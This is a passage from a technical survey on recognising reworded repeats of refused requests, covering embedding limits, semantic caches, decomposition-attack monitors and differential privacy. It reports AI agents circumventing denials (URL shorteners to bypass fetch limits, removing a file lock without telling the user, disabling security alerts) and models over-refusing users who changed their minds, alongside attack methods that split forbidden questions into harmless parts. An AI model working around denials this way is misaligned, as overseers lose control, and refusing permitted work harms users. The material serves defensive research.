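As an earlier section explained, a requester can find the woman's salary with ten queries that differ only in a threshold, such as "earns more than $100,000" and "earns more than $75,000". A detector that can't distinguish these numbers would treat the queries as the same question, so if it allowed the first, it might allow the other nine as harmless repeats.

*TabEmbed* (2026) found a similar weakness in Qwen3-Embedding, a version of which Deng and colleagues had also tested. For conditions such as "Revenue greater than 500", the model's similarity scores often had almost no relation to whether a value met the condition. A model trained specifically on tables did much better, so at least some of the problem comes from how developers train general-purpose models.

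### Training on difficult pairs

Word overlap can mislead models that judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, only some of which were paraphrases. Models confused, for example, "flights from New York to Florida" with "flights from Florida to New York". The best paraphrase detectors of the time got less than 40% of the pairs right, but reached 85% after training on such pairs. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) addressed the opposite error, using paraphrases that share as few words as possible.

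Training an embedding model in this way can make it worse at search. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained four models to separate sentences from near-copies with a negation, a swapped role or a changed spatial relation. Search quality on a standard set of tasks fell by 8% to 9% for three of the models and by 40% for the fourth. The training helped with negation and spatial relations, but sentences with swapped roles still overlapped with the other types.

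One explanation draws on earlier geometric work. A search engine needs the embedding of "the dog bit the man" to be close to those of other texts about dogs, men and biting. The simplest way to do this is to add the embeddings for all three together. But a sum is the same in any order, so "the man bit the dog" gets the same embedding. Moving the two sentences apart uses up room in the embedding space that the model needs to group texts by topic.

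### How much can a fixed list of numbers represent?

Whether two requests are equivalent often depends on which records they cover, and a table has a vast number of possible groups of records. Weller, Boratko and colleagues proved a limit on how many such groups embeddings can distinguish (*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, 2025).

Suppose each of n items has an embedding of d numbers, scaled so that its arrow has length 1. For any group of k items, there should be a request whose embedding scores every item in the group higher than every item outside it, with a gap of at least 2γ. Then

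d ≥ ln(number of possible groups) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof has three steps:

1. Requests for two different groups need embeddings at least 2γ apart, because some item must score high for one request and low for the other, and vice versa.
2. A ball of radius γ around each request's embedding therefore doesn't overlap any of the others.
3. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them, and so at most that many groups.

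With a gap of 0.2, embeddings need at least 135 numbers each to handle groups of 100 out of a thousand items, and any common model provides that many. Groups of 1,000 out of a million require at least 3,296. Web search systems mostly use fewer than 1,000, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. The true requirement is higher than these minimums. For pairs out of 100 items, the formula gives 4, but when Weller and colleagues let a computer adjust the embeddings freely, the embeddings needed more than 18.

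The theorem applies to systems that must be able to pick out every possible group. It does not show that embeddings can't recognise ordinary paraphrases or identify which groups will cause trouble.

Weller and colleagues also tested real models on LIMIT, a set of 50,000 short texts about what people like, such as "Jon likes apples". Each of 1,000 questions, such as "Who likes apples?", had exactly two correct texts. The models struggled to get even 20% of the correct texts into their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 texts, even their top 20 results missed some of the correct texts. Embeddings with only twelve numbers per text can solve that version if the numbers are optimised directly, so embedding size can't be the only reason the models failed.

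A keyword search came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, but its score fell by almost 90% when Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the small version with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every question in the small version correctly when given all 46 texts and all 1,000 questions together.

### Wrong answers from caches

Companies already use similarity to decide whether two questions are the same, to save money. A semantic cache stores a language model's answers and, when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one, returns the stored answer instead of running the model again. If the cache matches the wrong question, the user may get a wrong answer. Researchers can count these mismatches, so semantic caches provide good evidence about similarity matching.

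In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) found that correct and incorrect matches among 45,000 classification prompts had heavily overlapping similarity scores. The best threshold also varied widely from one stored prompt to another, so no single threshold suited them all.

Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested caches on five collections of chat prompts, web searches and other requests. They tested each collection with wrong answers limited to 0.5%, 1% and 2% of all queries, for a total of 15 tests.

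| Fixed threshold | Tests in which the cache exceeded the limit | Worst error, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 6 of 15 | 10.3 times |
| 0.98 | 6 of 15 | 8.0 times |
| 0.99 | 5 of 15 | 5.2 times |

In the worst case, about 5% of all queries got a wrong answer from the cache. These thresholds were also strict enough to miss real repeats. "Best workout plan for weight loss" and "best workout routine to lose weight" scored only 0.89, although a human reviewer judged the stored answer correct for both.

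Errors are worst when requests follow a template. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested GPTCache, a widely used semantic cache, on shopping prompts that looked alike but never repeated, and every answer the cache reused was wrong. Requests to a staff database also follow templates, with the same words around a different name, department or amount.

Some caches do better. Schroeder and colleagues' system learns a separate threshold for each stored prompt, and in Cui and colleagues' tests it stayed within the limit in 14 of 15 cases. Cui and colleagues' own system, which pools evidence from related questions and keeps a running estimate of its errors, stayed within it in all 15. Both systems learn from feedback they get when they run the language model instead of reusing an answer, because they can then check whether the stored answer would have been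 right.

An access control gets no such feedback, because a requester won't report that an answer completed a leak. The caches' limits are also averages over ordinary traffic. If a detector misjudges 0.5% of requests, a determined requester can keep rewording a denied request until the detector misjudges it.

### Most alarms would be false

In the first section's example, five in six alarms were false because few reworded requests were attempts to get withheld information. The share of false alarms is even higher when a detector checks every request, because repeats of denied requests are a smaller fraction of all requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests, and 100 of them are reworded repeats of denied ones. A detector that catches 95% of the repeats and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred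 is correct.

In general, if p is the share of requests that are repeats, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

When repeats are rare, f matters far more than d. Catching all 100 repeats instead of 95 would add only five correct alarms. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect:

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
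|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about programs that watch computer systems for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate was the limiting factor in their performance.

The 1% in this example is optimistic for similarity matching. Frias tested nine embedding set-ups on two tasks, using five thresholds taken from existing software or vendors' advice. For the best combination, the average of the detection rate and the share of acceptable pairs passed was 0.70. A detector that caught 70% of repeats and flagged 30% of everything else would have the same average. In the example, it would raise about 300,000 false alarms to find 70 repeats.

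### Choosing what to examine

Refusing a request because of one of these alarms would usually affect an honest person, but an alarm can also start a closer check. In the example, the detector reduces a million requests to about 10,000. Suppose a second check confirms 90% of the real repeats among those and wrongly confirms 1% of the others. It would flag about 86 repeats and 100 honest requests, so nearly half of its flags would be correct. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which is doubtful if both rely on wording.

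Similarity suits the first stage, picking out pairs to test, because its errors matter less there. The department total and the men's total have very similar wording, so they are a good pair to test for whether subtracting one from the other would reveal anything. *KGCache* (2026), which reuses background facts retrieved for similar questions, calls similarity "only a retrieval signal". On the harder of its two question sets, the facts for matched questions never overlapped completely at any similarity threshold. The final answers were still almost as accurate as without the cache, because a partial match is often good enough for answering questions, but it is not good enough for deciding whether an answer would expose somebody.

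The second check needs different information from the first. A common choice is a reranker, a model that gives each of the closest matches a new score, often by reading the two texts together. But adding a reranker does not automatically solve the problem. In *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) tested ten rerankers on 74,265 sentence pairs, using nine embedding models to choose the candidates. They measured how often matches were correct as a cache went from reusing few answers to reusing many. The best embedding model alone scored 0.445, compared with about 0.81 for a perfect ordering, and no reranker improved on it. Some rerankers ordered pairs well but gave scores that worked badly with a fixed threshold.

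A model trained to reject near-copies that differ in meaning can do better. Ralev and colleagues compared sentences word by word instead of using one embedding per sentence. A standard word-by-word method, which takes the best match for each word, was good at finding relevant texts but gave these near-copies almost the same score as real matches. A small neural network that learned from the whole pattern of word matches told the two apart much more reliably.

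The second check also has to finish before the system answers, because a disclosed salary can't be taken back. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes a cache in which a language model judges doubtful matches in the background, because making users wait would remove much of the benefit. That delay is acceptable in a cache because the result can still be used to correct the cache for the next user.

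Checking for similarity first also limits what the second check can find. If someone asks for "the pay of employee 4417" and the similarity search does not match it to the refused request about the woman's salary, the pair never reaches the second check.

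## Can a system judge that a new request serves an end already refused?

A system can check whether granting a new request would bring about what an earlier refusal prevented, rather than whether the two requests resemble each other. This test would connect "the pay of employee 4417" with the refused request for the woman's salary, because both answers reveal the same number. It also works for requests to perform actions.

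Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle its payments. The agent proposes to pay $4,000 to account 8812, and the system refuses because nobody has approved that recipient. A $4,000 transfer to the office's cleaning firm is scheduled for Friday. The agent now proposes to edit that transfer, replacing the firm's account number with 8812.

| | Refused request | New request |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Pay $4,000 to account 8812 | Change the account number on Friday's transfer to the cleaning firm to 8812 |
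| Tool | Create a payment | Edit a transfer |
| Result | Account 8812 receives $4,000 | Account 8812 receives $4,000 |

The refused payment and the edit to 8812 share 3 of 13 different words, an overlap of 0.23. If the cleaning firm had changed banks, an honest correction might be the same sentence as the edit with 5530 in place of 8812, an overlap of 0.83. The edit's wording is therefore much closer to the honest correction than to the refused payment. A program that applied each proposal to a copy of the payment schedule and checked who would get the money would match the edit to the refused payment.

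### Describing the refused result

To compare results, the system needs a description of the result it refused. Several descriptions fit the agent's first proposal:

- "$4,000 to account 8812" would let a payment of $3,999 through.
- "Any money to account 8812" would stop the smaller payment, but it would also block the account after the finance manager had approved it, and it would miss a second account belonging to the same person.
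- "Any money to an account that nobody has approved" handles all of these cases, because it states the reason for the refusal.

A system that stores only the refused request can't tell which description applies, so it should store the reason too.

The agent may also reach the refused result through more than one request. It could add 8812 to the list of approved recipients and then pay it. The first step sends no money, and the second pays an approved account. Adding recipients is routine when a new supplier starts, so this step is a repeat only if the agent takes it to complete the refused payment. The system would have to judge the agent's purpose, which the payment schedule doesn't show.

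A system can avoid judging whether a new request serves a refused end by checking where the details of the action came from. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a method in which an agent whose action breaks a rule has to rewrite it as a database query that fills in the details from stored records. A program then checks the details and the records behind them. For payments, the rule might be that account numbers must come from a supplier table that only the finance manager can change. Account 8812 would then be rejected both in a new payment and in an edit to an existing one. The method depends on someone writing the right rule in advance.

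When a request is for information, the result is what the requester would know afterwards. The audit expert calculates this for sums, but no equation describes what someone learns from a paragraph of advice, so a language model usually has to judge it. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, found that reasoning models reversed a substantial share of their verdicts when they judged the same cases repeatedly. Inconsistent verdicts help a requester who keeps trying. If a judge wrongly approves a denied request 5% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

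To remedy this, Mazza and Levi split a written policy into narrow questions for small models and use ordinary code to do the counting and combine the answers. The system's verdicts hardly changed between runs. None of their four test tasks involved recognising a refused request, but the same approach could apply here. For example, code can check, without a language model, whether an account is on the approved list.

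### Harmless parts of a refused question

Results are harder to judge when each request contributes only part of them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants do.

Brown and colleagues measured how much such decomposition helps, using questions that a weak model without safeguards gets wrong, a strong model with safeguards refuses, and a strong model willing to answer can solve. Of the 4,800 biology questions they generated, 50 met all three conditions. Asked directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3.0% correctly and GPT-5 1.3%. Their scores were low mostly because they refused. When a weak model divided each question into parts, put only the parts to the strong model and combined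 the answers, the scores rose to 46.0% and 50.6%. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for some of the increase.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a detector could tell parts of refused questions from parts of similar questions that models willingly answer. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen unsafe prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, scored 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attack raised its score to 0.76.

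The stateful defence scores every prompt in a user's history and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the stored list and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the system refuses all of that user's later requests.

| Judge | AUC for single prompts | AUC using the stored list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, after training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
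| Llama-3-70B, a larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained much more from the history, probably because it was better at identifying what the prompts had in common. Keeping the most suspicious prompts also worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because ordinary questions soon push older prompts out of a short history. But when simulated attackers mixed in many harmless questions, every detector raised far more false alarms. The defence also assumes that the provider can link all of a person's queries to one account, a weakness discussed earlier.

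A sequential monitor judges each new message together with the conversation so far. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2026) developed this idea in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. According to Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, such monitors can be effective when the whole exchange stays visible in one conversation. If someone opens a new chat for each part of a task, no single conversation contains the whole exchange.

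### Searching other conversations for the same aim

Liao and colleagues try to reconnect the parts. Their example is a person who asks, in separate chats, about the security features of tickets, printing images at home, photos for online listings, and resale websites. The questions concern different subjects, but together they could serve a plan to sell fake concert tickets. The defence works in two stages:

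1. It searches a store of past queries for those most likely to serve the same aim as the new one.
2. It gives the new query and the retrieved ones to a language model, which infers what task they support and decides whether it is harmful.

Ordinary embeddings group texts by subject and wording, so Liao and colleagues retrained MiniLM, a small embedding model with 22 million parameters, to place fragments of the same aim closer together and fragments of different aims further apart.

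They took their test data from Chen, Joshi and colleagues. Each aim has several fragments, and only the aim is labeled harmful or benign. For each fragment, they measured what share of the other fragments with the same aim appeared among its ten closest matches. They repeated the test after a language model had paraphrased the queries. In a separate test, they hid the fragments among 50,000 real chatbot queries and checked whether each fragment's closest match had the same aim. They then made this test harder by adding, for each fragment, five queries that looked similar but had different aims.

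| Embedding model | Same-aim fragments found in top ten | After paraphrasing | Closest match correct among 50,000 real queries | With look-alikes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a general model | 71.9% | 58.8% | 88.2% | 71.4% |
| MiniLM before retraining | 69.1% | 53.0% | 88.2% | 69.7% |
| MiniLM after retraining | 76.6% | 64.9% | 95.7% | 77.2% |

Retraining improved results in every comparison, and the small retrained model beat a general one with over 25 times as many parameters. But paraphrasing still lowered the retrained model's score by 11.7 percentage points, only slightly less than the general model's drop of 13.1. Adding fragments from 24 unrelated aims lowered the retrained model's top-hit rate only to 91.0%, a smaller drop than look-alikes caused. With both look-alikes and unrelated fragments present, the five models found a correct closest match for 88.0%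 to 95.7% of benign fragments but only 51.3% to 62.2% of harmful ones, which a defender most needs to connect.

The second stage also missed many harmful fragments. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and only one retrieved query, the system flagged 49.5% of the paraphrased harmful fragments. With five retrieved queries it flagged 76.5%, and 91.2% of its flags were correct. Even when Liao and colleagues gave the judge five fragments known to have the same aim, it flagged only 77.5%. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, was more often right when it flagged a fragment, but it flagged only 58.5% of the harmful fragments when the retrained model retrieved the queries.

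Every query in that second test was a fragment of an aim in the dataset. Harmful aims would be much rarer in a real service, so a much smaller share of flags would be correct, as with the rare repeats in the previous section.

### Better models give more useful parts

Liao and colleagues argue that the problem grows as models improve. Suppose a requester asks k separate questions and then combines the answers, and call the probability that this produces something forbidden the risk. They compare the risk for an actual model with the risk for an ideal one that perfectly reproduces the pattern of answers in its training data. If Δ is the model's average excess loss, a measure of how far its answers depart from the ideal, then

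|model's risk − ideal risk| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits the difference in probability for one answer to √(Δ/2). The excess losses of separate answers add up, so the limit for k answers is √(kΔ/2), and combining the answers can't widen the gap. With five questions, the two risks differ by at most 16 percentage points if Δ is 0.01 and at most 5 if Δ is 0.001. So if the training data contain the pieces of a forbidden plan, a better model comes closer to supplying them all.

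The formula is less useful for long answers because excess loss accumulates with length. A model with an excess loss of 0.01 per word has a Δ of 2 over 200 words, and the limit for five answers is then 2.2. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a limit of 2.2 is uninformative.

Liao and colleagues trained networks on the separate facts behind 100 how-to instructions but not on the instructions themselves. Larger networks gave the unseen instructions a higher probability. The researchers also split 600 harmful aims into five questions each and put the questions to eight existing models, which answered about 90% of them without any refusal. Four language models compared the recombined answers and tended to rate those from larger Qwen and Gemma models as more useful for the harmful aim.

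Liao and colleagues note that automated judges can't replace expert review and that their experiments don't show how common such attacks are. A provider using the defence would have to store and search private conversations, and people could evade it by using several accounts or adding unrelated queries. The search could also combine an honest person's unrelated questions into what looks like a harmful plan. They therefore present the method as a way to select cases for attention, not as a complete defence.

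### AI agents that carry on after a denial

An AI agent can look for another route after a denial without being asked to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Anthropic attributes most of this to Claude persisting and working around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

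The URL shorteners closely match the payment example. Some of Anthropic's fetch tools limit the length of web addresses to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. A shortened address satisfies the limit and leads to the same page. The police tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted about a homicide is different. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms, so a purpose test would have had no earlier refusal to compare the request with.

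Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, and it cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations. On the day Anthropic published the report, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

Many retries simply repeat the blocked action. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guardrail that blocks tool calls that break a policy. When the guardrail gave no reason, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions, almost two attempts each. When it gave an explanation, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all the models tested, explanations cut blocked calls from 983 to 719.

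Some of the retries were legitimate. An agent that lacked a customer's confirmation could get it and then make the same call again. Agents recovered from a denial this way 48 times with explanations and 34 times without. A rule against every repeat of a denied action would have blocked all 48, even though the circumstances had changed.

A retry can also lose the first attempt's approval. In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), a user confirmed a flight booking, the first attempt failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without telling the user. The guardrail treated the confirmation as used up and blocked the second attempt, so the agent passed the user to a human. *NOMOS* argues that a retry needs its own authorisation because an agent's later attempts can drift from what the user approved, but in this case the rule stopped a booking the user wanted.

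Developers using *AC4A* (2026) can also choose among four settings for how an agent reacts to a denial. The most cautious include asking the user for the missing permission. In the riskiest, the agent keeps retrying until the system has automatically created the permission it needs, which provides no security beyond a log of the permissions added. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), on the software that connects models to their tools, recommends that a refusal say who or what refused and, for strict rules, forbid workarounds. The paper leaves open whether models retry a refused action in another spelling, and says the message can discourage this but can't prevent it.

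An agent's purpose is easier to judge than a person's because the system can record every step the agent takes. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checks whether an agent changed a permission, path or tool after a refusal in order to complete the refused action. In one case, which the audit rates as severe, an agent found that a file was locked, removed the lock, made its edit in the next step and never told the user. Looking at the file's permissions counts as diagnosis because it changes nothing.

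This test depends on the order of events as well as their result, and it requires the agent to have been refused and to have understood the refusal. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to monitoring notifications. Checking the result would catch this, but a test based on purpose might excuse it.

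OpenAI also tests whether its agents bypass explicit denials, but warns that models may recognise a test and behave differently. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests may overstate how often agents ignore a denial.

### When a person's history counts against them

A system that infers purpose from past requests can also mistake an honest person for an attacker. Suppose 2% of an honest user's questions look suspicious on their own. Someone who has asked 50 questions will have about one suspicious question on record, while someone who has asked 1,500 will have about 30, enough to fill a list like the one Brown and colleagues used. A judge who sees only that list will see only suspicious questions. The simulated users in Brown and colleagues' study had asked at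 most 400 questions.

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied how assistants treat people who change their minds, though not in cases involving access controls. Six models each spent ten rounds discussing a simulated executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex with that executive. In two versions, the executive mostly stood by the decision and then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In another, the executive came to regret the decision and then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return.

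Five of the models wrote all 130 messages when given the same requests with no earlier conversation. After the conversation, the six models wrote 197 of 270. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote four of 45, while GPT-5.5 wrote all 45. Of the 49 replies that questioned or delayed the request without refusing, 46 cited something about the user, usually their own earlier statements. The models were treating a change of mind as a reason to withhold work, although nothing in the requests was forbidden.

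Yang also collected public complaints, including one from an engineering student who wanted help choosing electrical parts for an aerospace project. The student said an assistant refused on safety grounds when they were logged in to their usual account but helped in detail when they were signed out. One unverified report can't show that the account history caused the refusal, but a purpose test could make this kind of error.

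An earlier refusal affects models differently. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models for a critical opinion about a type of institution, either directly or after they had refused a larger version of the request. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger request, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The final request was identical in both cases, so the models were not applying a common test of whether it served an end they had already refused.

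The models did respond to a change in what the request would produce. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then complied every time for 263 of them. Explaining a topic after refusing to give instructions can be correct, because the two let the requester do different things, but only if the explanation isn't detailed enough to serve as instructions.

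Access controls have a better reason to consult a requester's history than Yang's assistants did, because someone with authority refused the earlier request. They can still limit the harm to honest people by counting only the requests and answers that contribute to the refused result. If a colleague was refused the woman's salary last month and now asks for average pay across the science departments, the system should check whether that average, combined with what the colleague already knows, would reveal her salary. It should not treat the colleague's general curiosity about pay as evidence that the average would reveal it.

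## Which defences work without recognising the repeat?

Some defences never compare a request with earlier ones. They limit what a system's answers can reveal when combined, or they keep the secret out of the data that a request can reach, so rewording a request does not get around them.

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker can rebuild most of a system's secret data if the system answers enough questions accurately enough, even if it adds noise to every answer and no two questions are the same. This is a strong reason to want defences that work without recognising repeats.

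### Rebuilding a database from noisy counts

Suppose a company has 500 employees, and the secret is which of them earn more than $100,000. The attacker knows everything else about the staff and uses those facts to describe groups. For each group, the attacker asks how many members are high earners, and every answer is within 25 of the truth. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the attack:

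1. Ask about every possible group.
2. Find any list of 500 yes-or-no guesses that fits all the answers to within 25. At least one exists, because the true list fits.
3. Accept that list. It is wrong about at most 100 people.

Suppose a list is wrong about more than 100 people. Then it must mark either more than 50 high earners as low or more than 50 low earners as high. In the first case, the attacker's questions include one about how many of exactly those mismarked people are high earners. The true count is above 50 and the list implies 0, so no answer can be within 25 of both, and the attacker would have rejected the list. The second case works the same way. In general, if there are n people and every error is at most αn, the attacker learns the secret for all but 4αn of them.

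Nobody can ask about all 2⁵⁰⁰ groups. Dinur and Nissim's more practical attack asks about random groups, and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to n. It needs the errors in the answers to be well below √n, and √n is 100 for a company of 10,000 people.

Suppose that company's answers are always within 5 of the truth. If a list fits the answers, its count for each group asked about is within 10 of the true count. If a list is wrong about 2,000 people, its count for a random group is typically off by about 22, and is within 10 of the true count for at most 36% of groups. Each random question has at least a 64% chance of eliminating such a list. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, but 7,000 random questions would almost certainly eliminate every list that is wrong about 2,000 people or more.

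A computer can't search that many lists one by one. Dinur and Nissim therefore allowed each guess to be a fraction between 0 and 1, found a fitting set by linear programming, and rounded the results. Dwork and Yekhanin later showed in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* that n carefully chosen questions are enough and need far less calculation.

Detecting repeats would not stop these attacks, because each question is about a different group. Cohen and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau demonstrated a reconstruction attack in 2018, which led it to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy.

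The theorems don't rule out every accurate statistic. A system can answer some simple sets of questions, such as one count for each age, with smaller errors and without exposing anyone. Larger errors also don't guarantee privacy. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a system could answer every question from a random half of its records. The errors would prevent the attacker from rebuilding the whole database, but the people in that half would have no real protection.

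### Charging every answer to a budget

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the answers. Take two versions of a database that differ in one person's record. In the definition that Khavkin and Toch (2025), in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, use, a system satisfies differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[output in S, first version] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output in S, second version] + δ

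Epsilon (ε) measures privacy loss, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, including the woman's salary in the staff table makes any given answer at most about 10.5% more likely.

The system adds noise in proportion to the most that one person could change the answer. One person changes a count by at most 1, so with ε at 0.1, the usual noise has a standard deviation of about 14.

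A smaller ε gives more protection. The effect is easiest to see for somebody who already has a 10% suspicion about a person. With δ at 0, the answers can raise that suspicion only so far:

| Total ε | Highest possible suspicion |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 7 | 99.2% |
| 10 | 99.96% |

Privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argues in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* that values such as ε = 7 are not a great guarantee.

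Each answer uses up part of a total, called the privacy budget. Under simple composition, the losses add up, so 100 answers at 0.1 cost 10. A tighter formula, advanced composition, takes into account that the worst case is unlikely to happen on every answer. For m answers, each with a loss of ε₀, the total is at most

√(2m × ln(1/δ)) × ε₀ + m × ε₀ × (e^ε₀ − 1)

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Simple sum | Tighter formula, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
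|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 400 | 40 | 13.8 |

A system may use whichever total is lower. In this example, the simple sum is lower for up to 28 answers.

This accounting handles reworded repeats without recognising them. "Women in computer science" and "computer science staff who are not men" each use 0.1 of the budget, as does any unrelated question. If a requester asks for the same count in 100 different ways and averages the answers, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 14 to 1.4, but the questions use a total of 10 under the simple sum. A single answer with ε at 10 would have had a standard deviation of 0.14, so repeating the question gives a noisier result for the same budget.

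A system can still save budget by storing its answers and returning the same one when it recognises a repeat. If it misses a repeat, it spends budget unnecessarily, but the total loss stays within the limit. As long as the charges don't depend on the data, running out of budget doesn't leak anything either, because the requester could have predicted the refusal by adding them up.

### Noise and shared budgets

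Noise of 14 hardly matters in a count of a million people, but it makes a count of 34 useless. Totals are harder to protect. If the staff database caps salaries at $200,000, the noise on a total with ε at 0.1 has a standard deviation of about $2.8 million. That is almost as large as the computer science total of $3,051,500, and about 6% of the whole company's payroll of around $45 million.

Once the budget is used up, the system must refuse every question that needs a new answer from the data. As with query auditing, a shared budget lets one analyst use up everybody's allowance, while separate budgets let analysts combine their answers. If three analysts have budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2, simply adding them gives 3.5.

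*Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses less privacy budget when several analysts ask the same question. It first produces the most accurate answer that any of the analysts may have, then adds more noise to it for each of the others. The noisier versions contain no extra information, so the three analysts together learn no more than the one with a budget of 2. The method doesn't work with every kind of noise. It also saves budget only when the system recognises that the questions are the same, so a reworded version still uses budget separately.

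*DProvDB* (2023) describes a system with a limit for each analyst and another for all analysts combined. The shared limit restricts the damage if analysts break a rule against sharing answers, and the individual limits stop any one analyst from using up the shared limit.

Without a shared limit, extra accounts weaken the privacy guarantee. Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, calculated the effect for services that search a company's documents and add noise to the scores that rank them. If each account has a privacy loss of 1, ten colluding accounts have a joint loss of about 3.16, and fifty about 7.07. The loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of accounts because each account gets independent noise. Burnat proposes checking the guarantee for a stated maximum number of colluding accounts, but concedes that attackers who vary their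 behaviour may evade the method for estimating how many accounts are colluding.

### Budgets in current use

Khavkin and Toch surveyed 140 commercial and government deployments. The median ε was 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profits, compared with 0.1 in academic research. Some organisations chose ε to keep their results useful, some followed regulations or common practice, and some chose it arbitrarily.

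A published privacy loss figure can mislead, because organisations may count the loss per day, per month or per release. Khavkin and Toch converted figures for continuing data collection to a daily rate where they could. A product with a daily loss of 2.7 for the same person would reach 81 in 30 days if the daily losses are simply added.

Desfontaines keeps a public list of deployments, *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, which includes these:

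| Deployment | ε | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, emoji suggestions | 4 | One user for one day |
| Apple, discovering new words | 16 | One user for one day |
| Google, pandemic mobility reports | 2.64 | One user for one day |
| Israel's health ministry, births in 2014 | 9.98 | One birth |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics | 34.9 | One user, for one analyst in one month |

LinkedIn's is the only system on his main list that lets people send their own queries. Each query adds 0.15 to the analyst's privacy loss, which is capped at 34.9 a month. The same query sent twice in a day gets the same noise, which blocks the simplest averaging attacks. But the total resets each month, and each analyst has a separate cap. The guarantee is strong for a single answer, but at 34.9 the mathematical limit on what an analyst could learn is practically meaningless. An attack wouldn't necessarily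 be easy, because the limit describes the worst case.

Creţu and colleagues also tested their automatic attack finder on a simple system with a privacy budget. With ε at 5 and 10, it found attacks whose accuracy was close to the best possible, so large budgets can leave a real risk as well as a theoretical one.

Designers have little official guidance on how large a privacy budget to set. In *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) observe that the few published values are becoming "de facto benchmarks". They propose that NIST host a public registry, which already has more than 30 entries. NIST published its final *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025.

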